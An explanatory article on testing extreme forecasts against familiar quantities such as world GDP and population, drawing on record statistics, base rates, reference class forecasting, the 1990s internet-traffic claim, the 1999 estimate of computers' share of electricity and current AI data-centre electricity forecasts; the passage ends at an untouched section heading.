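# Judging extreme AI forecasts by comparing them with familiar quantities

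## How a magnitude check works

A magnitude check is a way of judging a forecast by comparing the number it implies with a familiar quantity. For example, someone might object that a product's predicted users would outnumber everyone alive, or that a company's predicted revenue would exceed the income of a large country or any revenue ever recorded. People often use these checks on large forecasts because they are quick and require little knowledge of the field. A check can expose an impossible forecast, but careful people have also used such checks to dismiss forecasts that came true, an error known as a false rejection.

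In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. (A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.) You and Bye then calculated that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the whole of today's world economy in about six years. The obvious objection is that no single industry could sell as much as the whole world now produces, so the forecast must be wrong. You and Bye agree that it is "not really a reasonable forecast", but they include it because it implies that either growth slows within six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

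A person making a magnitude check has to derive the number that the forecast implies, choose a familiar quantity to compare it with, and decide what exceeding that quantity would mean. Each step can go wrong on its own.

### Deriving the number and choosing the yardstick

This forecast assumes that revenue keeps tripling every year. Six triplings turn $105 billion into about $77 trillion, and revenue would reach world GDP, about $120 trillion, in 6.4 years. You and Bye get "about six" because they round threefold a year to tenfold every two years. The assumed growth rate affects the result much more than this rounding does. Revenue would take ten years to reach world GDP if it doubled each year, and seventeen if it grew 50% a year. Anyone who objects to the endpoint is therefore objecting to the assumption that growth stays constant for so long, and can still accept next year's figure.

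It is also easy to mistake a figure for a forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to show investors a "total addressable market" of more than $30 trillion. The article compares that figure with the GDP of China (smaller), the United States (about equal) and the world (four times as large). A total addressable market is the revenue a company would collect if it captured 100% of the relevant market, and Fortune notes that it does not forecast imminent sales. The figure is therefore not a prediction that Anthropic will earn as much as the United States produces, though the comparison can make it look like one. The $30 trillion may still be inflated, as figures in pitches to investors often are. To show that, a critic would have to examine what the market includes, rather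 than compare Anthropic's future sales with American GDP.

A forecast should be compared with a quantity of the same kind and from the same date, and world GDP is a poor match for the revenue forecast on both counts. GDP counts the value that each producer adds, while revenue counts everything a firm sells. The price of flour is counted in the miller's revenue and again in the baker's, so the sales of all the world's firms add up to far more than world GDP. AI industry revenue equal to world GDP would therefore be astonishing but not arithmetically impossible. The forecast is also for the early 2030s, while the GDP figure is today's. The world will presumably produce more in 2032 than in 2026, and how much more depends partly on AI's effect on output.

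### Ceilings and records

A yardstick can be either a ceiling or a record. A ceiling is a quantity that cannot be exceeded by a given date, such as the number of people alive or the energy a process can release, so a forecast above it must be wrong. A record is only the highest value seen so far, so a forecast above it would be unprecedented but could still be right.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and its owner forecasts that the number will triple every year. After two years it would have nine billion users, which is more than the world's population. The forecast must be wrong, however good the chatbot is and however eagerly people are signing up, unless "users" means accounts, since one person can hold several. A check against a true ceiling is therefore close to a proof, provided that the units agree. But it doesn't rule out the forecast of three billion users after one year.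 Growth must slow somewhere below the ceiling, and the ceiling alone doesn't determine where. You and Bye interpret the six-year figure similarly. They write that if AI revenue triples again in the coming year, "that's one down, five left to go."

A forecast can exceed a record without contradiction, since every earlier record was eventually broken. If a forecast would set a record, that counts as evidence against it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often such records are broken. Many yardsticks that sound like ceilings are only records. Today's world GDP, for example, is the highest so far, and next year's will probably be higher.

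### How surprising a new record is

If yearly values, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the chance that the next value sets a record depends only on how many came before it. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, a review of the mathematics of record-breaking, explains this with sticks. If n + 1 sticks of different lengths are laid in random order, the longest is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places, so the chance that it is last is 1/(n + 1). With 75 earlier values, the next one sets a record with probability 1/76, or 1.3%.

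Calculus gives the same result. Let F(x) be the probability that a single value falls below x, and f(x) the density of the values at x. A final value of x is a record if all n earlier values fell below it, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. The overall chance P of a record is therefore the integral of f(x)F(x)ⁿ over all x. Integration by parts turns that integral into 1 − nP, and solving P = 1 − nP gives 1/(n + 1). This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it holds for both bell-shaped data and data with wild extremes, as long as ties are impossible.

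The shuffling argument also covers forecasts that allow several years for the event. The chance that the highest of n + m values falls among the last m is m/(n + m). After 75 years of data, the chance of a record at some point in the next ten years is 10/85, about 12%. The rule applies to a record by any margin, so the chance that next year's value will be at least ten times the old record is less than 1.3%. How much less depends on the distribution.

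Everything rests on exchangeability, and a steadily rising series does not have it. Wergen treats the simplest such series, in which each value is a random draw plus a fixed upward step c, the drift. The chance of a record then no longer shrinks towards zero as the list grows. It levels off at a constant. For one convenient bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, there is an exact formula. With n earlier values the chance is

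(1 − e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᶜ),

where c measures the drift against the typical scatter of the draws. As c goes to zero the formula returns 1/(n + 1). With 75 earlier values and a drift of only a tenth of the scatter, the chance of a record is already 9.5%, seven times the figure for a series without drift. With a drift equal to the scatter it is 63%, and with three times the scatter 95%.

Real series lie all along this range. In *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) point to daily temperatures at European and American weather stations, where a warming trend that is small compared with the ordinary scatter is enough to explain the observed statistics of record heat. World GDP is near the other end, with a new high in all but a few years since 1950. Records can also keep occurring when the draws have no trend but their number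 grows, a case that Krug (2007) discusses for populations in *Records in a changing world*. If the number of companies entering a market doubles each year, the newest entrants make up about half of all that ever existed. If quality doesn't improve, the all-time best company is among them about half the time.

Counting the records a series already contains is a simple way to tell which kind it is. An exchangeable list of 76 values contains about five records on average, including the first value, which is automatically a record. If a series contains fifty, the 1.3% figure does not apply to it.

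If a quantity trends upward, forecasting that it will reach its highest level ever gives little reason for doubt. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Each figure was a record, which alone gave no reason to doubt the next one. Growth rates are more useful for this check. Corporate growth rates do not climb decade after decade as revenues do, so a growth rate that no company has ever reached is closer to a record in a series with no trend, which is less likely. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and this is a fair reason for scepticism.

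Even so, growth rates are only roughly exchangeable. A firm that grew fast last year is more likely than an average firm to grow fast this year. These two firms had already broken the pattern in 2025, and in 2026 they grew even faster from a higher base. The 1/(n + 1) rule works best before anything unusual has happened. Once a series has left its old range, it is more useful to look at how such departures have tended to continue.

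### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The 1.3% is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among past cases judged comparable. Those cases are called the reference class. A judgment should start from the base rate and then shift with evidence about the case at hand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented how badly people combine base rates with such evidence, and their best-known example is a problem about a taxi.

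*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) presents a version of the cab problem in which a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that they name each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

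Most people answer 80%, but the correct answer is 41%. In 100 such accidents, with cabs of each colour involved in proportion to their numbers, 15 would involve Blue cabs and 85 would involve Green ones. The witness would correctly call 12 of the Blue cabs Blue and mistakenly call 17 of the Green cabs Blue. Only 12 of those 29 reports of a Blue cab, or 41%, would be right. Despite the testimony, the cab was probably Green, because the chance that a cab is Blue (15%) is lower than the chance that the witness is wrong (20%).

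Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds come from the base rate, here 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The witness says "Blue" 80% of the time when the cab is Blue and 20% of the time when it is Green, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 12 to 17, which is again a probability of 41%.

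Tversky and Kahneman use "neglect" to mean ignoring the base rate or grossly underweighting it, which people do even when they know the figure. When their cab problem left out the witness, almost everyone correctly gave the base rate, 15%. Training doesn't always prevent neglect. In an experiment they describe, Harvard physicians, house officers and medical students considered a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. They were asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. Almost half said 95%, and only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, about 2%.

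People attend to a base rate more when it suggests a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the story so that the two companies were the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, presumably because respondents now pictured reckless Green drivers. The correct answer was still 41%. People probably treat magnitude checks the same way, giving little weight to "No company has grown like that" until somebody adds that markets saturate and easy improvements run out, two reasons You and Bye give for expecting a slowdown. These reasons make the base rate more vivid and may make it a better guide to the case at hand, but they don't change the frequency itself.

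Someone who rejects a forecast because it "would be a record" has considered only the prior odds. Suppose the 1.3% is the right base rate for some forecast, so the prior odds are 1 to 75. Evidence ten times more probable if the forecast is true than if it is false raises the odds to 10 to 75, or a probability of 12%. Reaching an even chance takes a likelihood ratio of 75. Arguments are rarely that strong, but a reliable measurement can be. If the witness in the taxi problem were right 99% of the time, the odds that the cab was Blue would be 15 × 99 to 85, or a probability of about 95%, with the same base rate. In a dispute over an extreme forecast, the defender can therefore err by ignoring the base rate, and the critic by ignoring the evidence.

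### The outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The inside view starts from the particular causes at work in the case being forecast. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so "neglect the statistics of the past", which makes their plans too optimistic.

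Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts the standard illustration, which is one of his own failures. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had given a forecast in line with everyone else's, without connecting it to the history he already knew. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody used.

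Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this instance a fluke, and one case would not show that the method works. His general argument is that the record of similar cases supplies a baseline, the prediction one would make knowing only the case's category, or reference class, and that details of the case should then shift it. To guess the height of a woman in New York, for example, one starts from the average for the city's women and adjusts upward on learning that her son plays centre for his high school basketball team. This is an informal use of Bayes' rule. Kahneman adds that the reference class must be "properly chosen".

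Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, turned the idea into a numerical procedure called reference class forecasting. His 2006 paper, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps. First, the forecaster finds a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The forecaster then builds a distribution of the past projects' outcomes, such as cost overruns, and finally places the new project in that distribution. In the class for British road planners, 80% of the 172 finished roads had overrun their estimates by 32% or less. A planner who will accept a 20% risk of going over budget should therefore add 32%, turning a £100 million estimate into £132 million.

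It was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Consultants applied the rail figures and found that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* now requires planners to take this kind of outside view when they adjust for optimism.

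Construction suits the method unusually well. Governments complete hundreds of roads and railways, and researchers can compare the final costs with the estimates. An overrun is a ratio, so a small bridge and one that costs a thousand times as much can belong to the same class. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over the 70 years for which data exist, so an overrun from decades ago is about as informative as a recent one. Overruns, unlike construction costs themselves, therefore come close to being exchangeable, as the values in the stick argument are.

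The numbers still changed in 2020, when the consultancy Oxford Global Projects revised them for the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, using data from several times as many projects.

| Project type | Projects in class, 2004 | Projects in class, 2020 | Median overrun, 2004 | Median overrun, 2020 | 80th percentile, 2004 | 80th percentile, 2020 |
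|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The typical rail overrun halved, while bad outcomes for roads became noticeably worse. These are large, well-documented classes in an old industry. The same consultants conclude that 20 to 30 similar past projects can be enough for useful insight, but that reference class forecasting beats other methods only when the projects are similar, large enough and numerous enough. They expect the best results from combining it with estimates built from the details of the project. Flyvbjerg is more critical of such inside details and calls a focus on them "the road to inaccuracy".

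Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to extreme forecasts about new technologies.

In everyday argument, people now use "outside view" for much looser reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained of this in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), which lists things people had called by the name: extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, reporting a gut sense that something is improbable, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction, which he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. A critic replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a term, and that remembering the outside view had often improved the critic's own predictions. Kokotajlo's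 distinction is useful for magnitude checks. "That would be larger than the world economy" can summarise a class of past cases with a known frequency, or it can express astonishment. The track record of Flyvbjerg's method supports only the first use.

### The reference class problem

Even with excellent data, choosing a base rate is difficult because any event belongs to many classes with different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For a new bridge in Britain, for example, one could use the median cost overrun for bridges and tunnels worldwide, which was 20% across 117 projects in the 2020 figures, or the British median, which was 51% across six. The British class resembles the new bridge more closely but is too small to trust, while the worldwide class is large but may be less relevant. Sorting by length, decade or contractor would give still other answers,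 and the data don't determine which is correct. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that versions of the problem also arise for accounts of probability that don't define it as frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many predictions at once, and claim that the problem is easier at scale. That gives some help to a transport ministry with many projects to forecast, but little to someone judging a single forecast about a single industry.

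Disputes over which reference class to use turn into what Stuart Armstrong, in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), calls "reference class tennis", with each side insisting that its favourite examples belong in the class and the other side's do not. Arguments over which class AI belongs to often take this form. Armstrong suggests treating a reference class as a crude regression and improving on it by asking which features of past cases drove their outcomes, then building a causal model that includes them. Once the model explains the data well, he argues, membership of a class no longer matters. This is sound advice when there are enough past cases to test the model, but with few or none, people end up disagreeing about which model to use instead of which class.

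## Internet traffic and computer electricity in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, executives, officials and journalists repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. This helped persuade investors to pay for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Simple multiplication shows that traffic could not have grown at that rate for six years. The comparison used a quantity close to a true upper limit, so nobody had to agree on a reference class first. A 1999 forecast that computers would soon use half of America's electricity failed because its starting figures were wrong. Forecasters now make similar comparisons for AI data centres.

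### The claim and the telecom boom

The figure came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company WorldCom that ran the largest internet backbone, a network of high-capacity, long-distance lines that carries traffic between smaller networks. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002), a Wall Street Journal article, traced the figure's first formal mention to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. The paper quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, who estimated that network traffic doubled every 100 days. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a report on the digital economy. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, was among the first to question it. He recalled in *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, that the department's reference led back to Inktomi's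 paper.

*Internet growth*, an article Odlyzko wrote at the end of the boom, gives later examples. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that the doubling proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand. In September 2000 Kevin Boyne, a UUNet executive, told the Washington Post that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

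Anyone who believed this expected a shortage of capacity, and more than a dozen companies built expensive networks to profit from it. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that companies had laid 100 million miles of optical fibre in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, and that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. A year later Dreazen put the share in use in the United States at 2.7%. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate, given to The Economist, that $150 billion was wasted in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

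### Six years of multiplication

In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) calculated how much traffic there would have been if it had doubled every three months, as claimed. That rate is a 16-fold increase each year. At the end of 1994 the main American backbone, which the National Science Foundation funded and measured carefully, carried about 15 terabytes (TB), or 15 trillion bytes, a month. Six years of 16-fold growth would multiply that by 16⁶, or nearly 17 million, to give about 250 million TB a month at the end of 2000. For 150 million American internet users, that is about 1.7 TB each per month, or 5 megabits per second (Mb/s) to every user around the clock.

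Most users could not have received a hundredth of that. Odlyzko points out that they connected through modems that carried at most 28 kilobits per second (kb/s), typically for less than an hour a day, and that they averaged about 5 kb/s while online. Most companies had lines that carried at most 1.5 Mb/s, shared by a whole office. The capacity of these connections set an upper limit on traffic. Even if traffic had doubled only every four months, it would have reached about 80 kb/s per user, nearly three times the maximum speed of a modem.

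Odlyzko's modem figures also allow a rough estimate of actual traffic. If 500 million people worldwide each spent an hour a day online at 5 kb/s, they would generate about 34,000 TB a month. Coffman and Odlyzko, working from scattered and often circumstantial evidence, estimated that American backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000 TB a month at the end of 2000. The two estimates agree partly by luck, since one covers home users worldwide and the other covers all American backbone traffic. Both are about one ten-thousandth of 250 million TB a month.

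The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates with the traffic that 16-fold yearly growth from 1994 would have produced. The last column assumes 150 million users in every year, which favours the claim because there were fewer users in the earlier years.

| December | Estimated traffic (TB a month) | Traffic if the claim were true (TB a month) | Implied flow per user, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
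| 1996 | 1,500 | 3,800 | 0.08 kb/s |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 61,000 | 1.2 kb/s |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 980,000 | 20 kb/s |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 16 million | 320 kb/s |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 250 million | 5,100 kb/s |

### What the check left open

The arithmetic refutes one growth rate over one period. It disproves Boyne's statement, which covered five years, but it was weak evidence against the claim when the claim first appeared in print. At the end of 1997 the implied flow was about 1 kb/s per user, which a modem could easily have carried. The ceiling became relevant only around the end of 1998.

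Hundt's claim about 1999 passes the check. If traffic had grown 16-fold that year from Coffman and Odlyzko's figure for 1998, it would have reached at most 128,000 TB a month. That is less than 3 kb/s per user, which people could have received by running their modems for a couple of hours a day. Only evidence about actual traffic could show that Hundt was wrong, and it was in print two years before the telecom crash. By October 1998, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) had estimated growth at about 100% a year.

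Between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, Internet traffic rose about ninetyfold, doubling every 3.7 months, so the claim was true for those two years. Over the full six years, traffic grew more than a thousandfold. Even the later pace of one doubling a year had no precedent in communications. Telephone traffic grew about 10% a year, traffic on the private data networks of large companies grew 30–40%, and the number of letters Americans received grew 5.6% a year between 1800 and 2000. Internet traffic kept doubling each year through the crash. Odlyzko estimated in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* that American backbones carried 40,000 to 70,000 TB a month at the end of 2001.

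Someone who judged internet forecasts by the history of the telephone would therefore have wrongly rejected accurate ones. The industry did something close to this. Coffman and Odlyzko write that around 1990, carriers and most equipment makers still expected traffic to grow roughly as fast as voice calls. They argued that they would not need wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many signals down one fibre in different colours of light. Within a decade, the industry was installing far too much capacity.

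The ceiling also applied only to that date. A steady 5 Mb/s was far more than a household modem could carry, but one high-definition video stream uses roughly that much today. If American traffic had kept doubling every year after 2000, it would have reached 250 million TB a month in about 2014. A ceiling based on people's connections therefore needs to specify the year it applies to.

Coffman and Odlyzko give an older example of the same arithmetic. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to just over 150,000. Thirty more years at that rate would have produced about 200 billion modems by 2000, or roughly 700 for every American. A person could own more than one modem, but nobody needs 700. Anyone who did this calculation in 1970 could have seen that growth had to slow at some point in the next three decades. But it gave no reason to doubt 60%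 growth in 1971, since the trend would not have reached one modem per American until about 1986.

Growth slowed almost at once to the 25–30% a year that forecasters had projected around 1970. That lower rate also looks extreme over thirty years, because it turns 150,000 modems into 120 million to 390 million. Coffman and Odlyzko find that data transmission grew about 30% a year through the 1970s, the 1980s and most of the 1990s.

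### Why the claim survived

The claim could be refuted by multiplication, yet it lasted for years after growth had slowed, partly because engineers and the public were often talking about different quantities. UUNet's executives mostly meant the capacity of their own network, but listeners thought they meant all internet traffic. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked one of those executives, John Sidgmore, about traffic growth, and Sidgmore replied about capacity, an exchange Odlyzko cites as a case of two industry insiders talking past each other. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Capacity could not have kept up the claimed pace for long either. From its size at the end of 1994, six years of 16-fold annual growth would have required over 600,000 of the fastest links then in common use from coast to coast, more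 than all the existing fibre could carry.

Good measurements had also disappeared after the National Science Foundation stopped running the backbone in 1995, because the companies that took over kept their figures private. In slides titled *Internet measurement* (claffy, 2001), the network researcher kc claffy repeated Odlyzko's check and noted that nobody had real traffic data from after 1995.

In 2010 Odlyzko asked the network engineers on the mailing list what they had believed at the time and summarised their answers. Newcomers at small firms had tended to take the claim seriously because their own traffic had sometimes exploded, in one case growing a thousandfold in two years. Veterans at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but did not say so in public, partly out of loyalty to colleagues. The claim was also useful to them, because managers who could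 say that the internet was exploding did not have to defend their expansion plans in detail.

Odlyzko found that at the end of 2000 AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. He persuaded its managers that traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share when its managers had thought it was losing it. Many of them seemed disappointed, which Odlyzko attributes to the fact that a story about losing share had helped them win resources.

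### Half of the electric grid

The traffic claim reappeared in May 1999 in a Forbes article on energy by Peter Huber, a columnist, and Mark Mills, a consultant. Mills was also science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal association. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute it started between Mills and Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency. Huber and Mills predicted that within a decade "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy."

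They built up the total from individual devices. They wrote that a typical PC with its accessories needed about 1,000 watts and that the average user was online 12 hours a week, which they said implied about 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. (Twelve hours a week at 1,000 watts is 624 kWh, but they thought business users spent longer online.) By their estimate, making a PC took another 1,000 kWh. Each computer also relied on two or three other machines, such as routers, which direct traffic, and servers, which store and send out websites. A large online company needed about a megawatt. Altogether they counted at least 100 million devices on the internet using 290 billion kWh, or 290 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. That was 8% of American demand, and including computers without an internet connection raised the share to 13%.

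Computers could in principle have come to use half of the grid's electricity, absurd as that must have sounded to many readers. By Huber and Mills's account, light bulbs and electric motors already used about half. Total demand was growing about 3% a year, so computers could go from 13% to half in ten years if their consumption grew about 18% a year, which is not a wild rate. The forecast failed because the starting share of 13% was wrong.

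In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) reviewed the longer report by Mills that the article drew on. They worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that had studied the electricity use of office equipment for years.

| Category | Mills (TWh a year) | Koomey and colleagues (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large online companies | 72 | 5.5 | 250 kW each, cut to 19 kW |
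| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | One server hosts several sites; 1.5 kW each, cut to 0.3 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Recalculated from electricity used per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 1,000 W, cut to 200 W; fewer hours |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 1,000 W, cut to 200 W; fewer hours |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | 1 kW each, cut to 0.3 kW or 0.05 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 1,500 kWh per PC, cut to 300 kWh |
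| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills had assumed that a typical mainframe drew about as much electricity as Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world. He based his web server figure on a count of websites, though one server can host dozens of them. Koomey and colleagues also warned against using the rated power on a machine's label, because electronic equipment usually draws only a third to a half of it.

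Mills had a reasonable defence of the 1,000 watts. Many PCs stay on for 50 hours a week, and 200 to 300 watts for 50 hours is about the same energy as 1,000 watts for 12 hours. Koomey and colleagues replied that people who leave a computer on all day mostly use it for other things, so those hours do not belong in a total for the internet. They argued that it was better to count all office and network equipment than to try to separate out the internet's part. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) reports that such a count came to about 3% of American electricity, including the energy used in manufacturing, compared with the 13% Mills had claimed. To go from 3% to half in a decade, computers' electricity consumption would have had to grow about 36% a year.

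Koomey also checked Mills's claim against national electricity sales. Retail sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, and 2.1% a year since then. If the internet had been adding as much demand as Mills said, growth should have sped up, especially in a booming economy. Koomey acknowledged that conclusive proof from national totals would take several more years of data.

The 8% figure spread anyway. Interactive Week reported that George W. Bush used it in a campaign speech in September 2000 and that investment banks had put it in their reports. Four years after the Forbes article, Huber and Mills wrote a piece, since republished by the Manhattan Institute, saying that later research had proved them right.

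Their forecast proved much too high. NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, compares it with a later estimate that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres are only one part of the digital economy, but PCs and phones could not have made up the difference between 2% and half. Data centres used 58 TWh in 2014, according to Berkeley Lab. Networks also quickly became more efficient. *The Internet Eats Up Less Energy Than You Might Think* (2021) reports that in 2020 the phone company Telefónica carried 45% more data with no extra energy, and the network operator Cogent carried 38% more while its electricity use fell 21%.

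### AI data centres

Consumption has more than tripled since then. American data centres used about 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to the latest report in Berkeley Lab's series, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). That is still less than the 290 TWh that Huber and Mills attributed to the internet in 1999, though their figure included home PCs, telephone exchanges and factories.

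Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. Reaching 649 TWh would take growth of about 23% a year. The 11.8% relies on a forecast of total demand from the body that oversees the grid's reliability, which expects consumption outside data centres to rise by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If that consumption stayed flat, 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total.

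Other forecasters give similar or higher figures, and they keep raising them. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from a research institute that works with the power industry, projects 9–17% by 2030, and its range for demand is 60% above its previous one. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects data centers to need 194 gigawatts (GW) and use 20% of American power by 2035. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, notes that this is 83% above the firm's forecast of seven months earlier and about 2.5 times its forecast of April 2025. A forecast that changes this much in 15 months should have wide error bars, though so far the forecasts have been too low, unlike those of 1999.

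Electricity demand from data centres also varies widely between states, and Oregon has already reached a share that sounds implausible for the whole country. Data centres there went from roughly 3% to 23% of electricity use within ten years and account for nearly all the growth in the state's power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). S&P Global (2026) expected data centre demand to grow 36% this year in Texas, to 13.5 GW, and to more than double in Indiana.

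### Whether the old rebuttal still applies

Most of the 1999 rebuttal corrected Mills's starting figure. That criticism does not apply to Smith and colleagues, who use the method Koomey recommended in response to Mills. They count the equipment that manufacturers ship, estimate how much power each machine actually draws, and add cooling and other overheads. Uncertain inputs still matter, but much less than they did. The largest single change they test, in which AI servers use more power when idle and run harder when answering users, raises the 2030 figure by about 20%, whereas Koomey and colleagues cut Mills's total by a factor of eight.

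Overestimates still happen. The new figure for 2024 is at the low end of Berkeley Lab's earlier range, mainly because companies had bought fewer AI chips than the lab thought and the lab revised its assumptions about how much power AI servers draw.

The argument that efficiency gains will offset growing demand has also weakened. Huber and Mills knew that machines were becoming more efficient, and cited a new Cisco router that handled 16 times the traffic of its predecessor on the same power. They expected demand to grow faster than such gains, and for more than a decade they were wrong. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the energy needed for each AI task is now falling faster than efficiency has ever improved in the history of energy, yet electricity demand from data centres worldwide rose 17% in 2025.

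Enlit World, a trade publication, reports from the same research that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while consumption at AI-focused centres rose 50% in 2025. If tasks had stayed the same size, those centres would have had to perform about 15 times as many, but part of the increase comes from more energy-intensive uses. Efficiency gains therefore don't show that demand will level off, though they seemed to in 2010. They could still overtake demand again if the use of AI grew more slowly, which no one can reliably forecast.

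In 1999, computers' electricity use would have had to grow 36% a year for a decade to reach half of the grid. Berkeley Lab's forecast requires growth of 23% a year for six years, from a larger base and at a time when companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new data centres. If electricity use by data centres and by the rest of the economy kept growing at the forecast's rates after 2030, data centres would reach half of American electricity in about 2042. That date is not a prediction, but it shows that half of the grid was never an upper limit, and that objections to such a share have to be based on the causes of growth.

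The grid may be a better limit. A utility may have to add lines and power stations before it can connect a new data centre. Smith and colleagues omit grid connections, supply chains and regulation because they could only guess at the effects. A shortage of connections could hold consumption below their forecast even if demand for AI stays strong. Developers are already trying to get around the shortage. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview, which found that a third of planned data centres would use their own power supply, mostly gas. Utility sales figures would leave out much of that electricity, so forecasts of total use and grid demand could soon differ considerably.

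People can also mistake capacity for use when they read connection figures, as they did with UUNet. A developer asks the utility for the most power a site could need plus a safety margin, and the site then draws less. Data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW, but a centre that requests one gigawatt may average much less than that over the year. Adding up connection requests and comparing the total with national generation repeats, on a larger scale, Mills's mistake of using the wrong power rating.

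The forecasts for 2030 assume that companies will buy and install the chips now on order, much as carriers installed fibre for traffic that never came. Unused fibre costs almost nothing to leave in the ground, but in Smith and colleagues' main scenario an idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power. If demand for AI fell short of the forecast, electricity use would therefore fall short by a smaller percentage.

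## Physical arguments against flight, atomic energy and cold fusion

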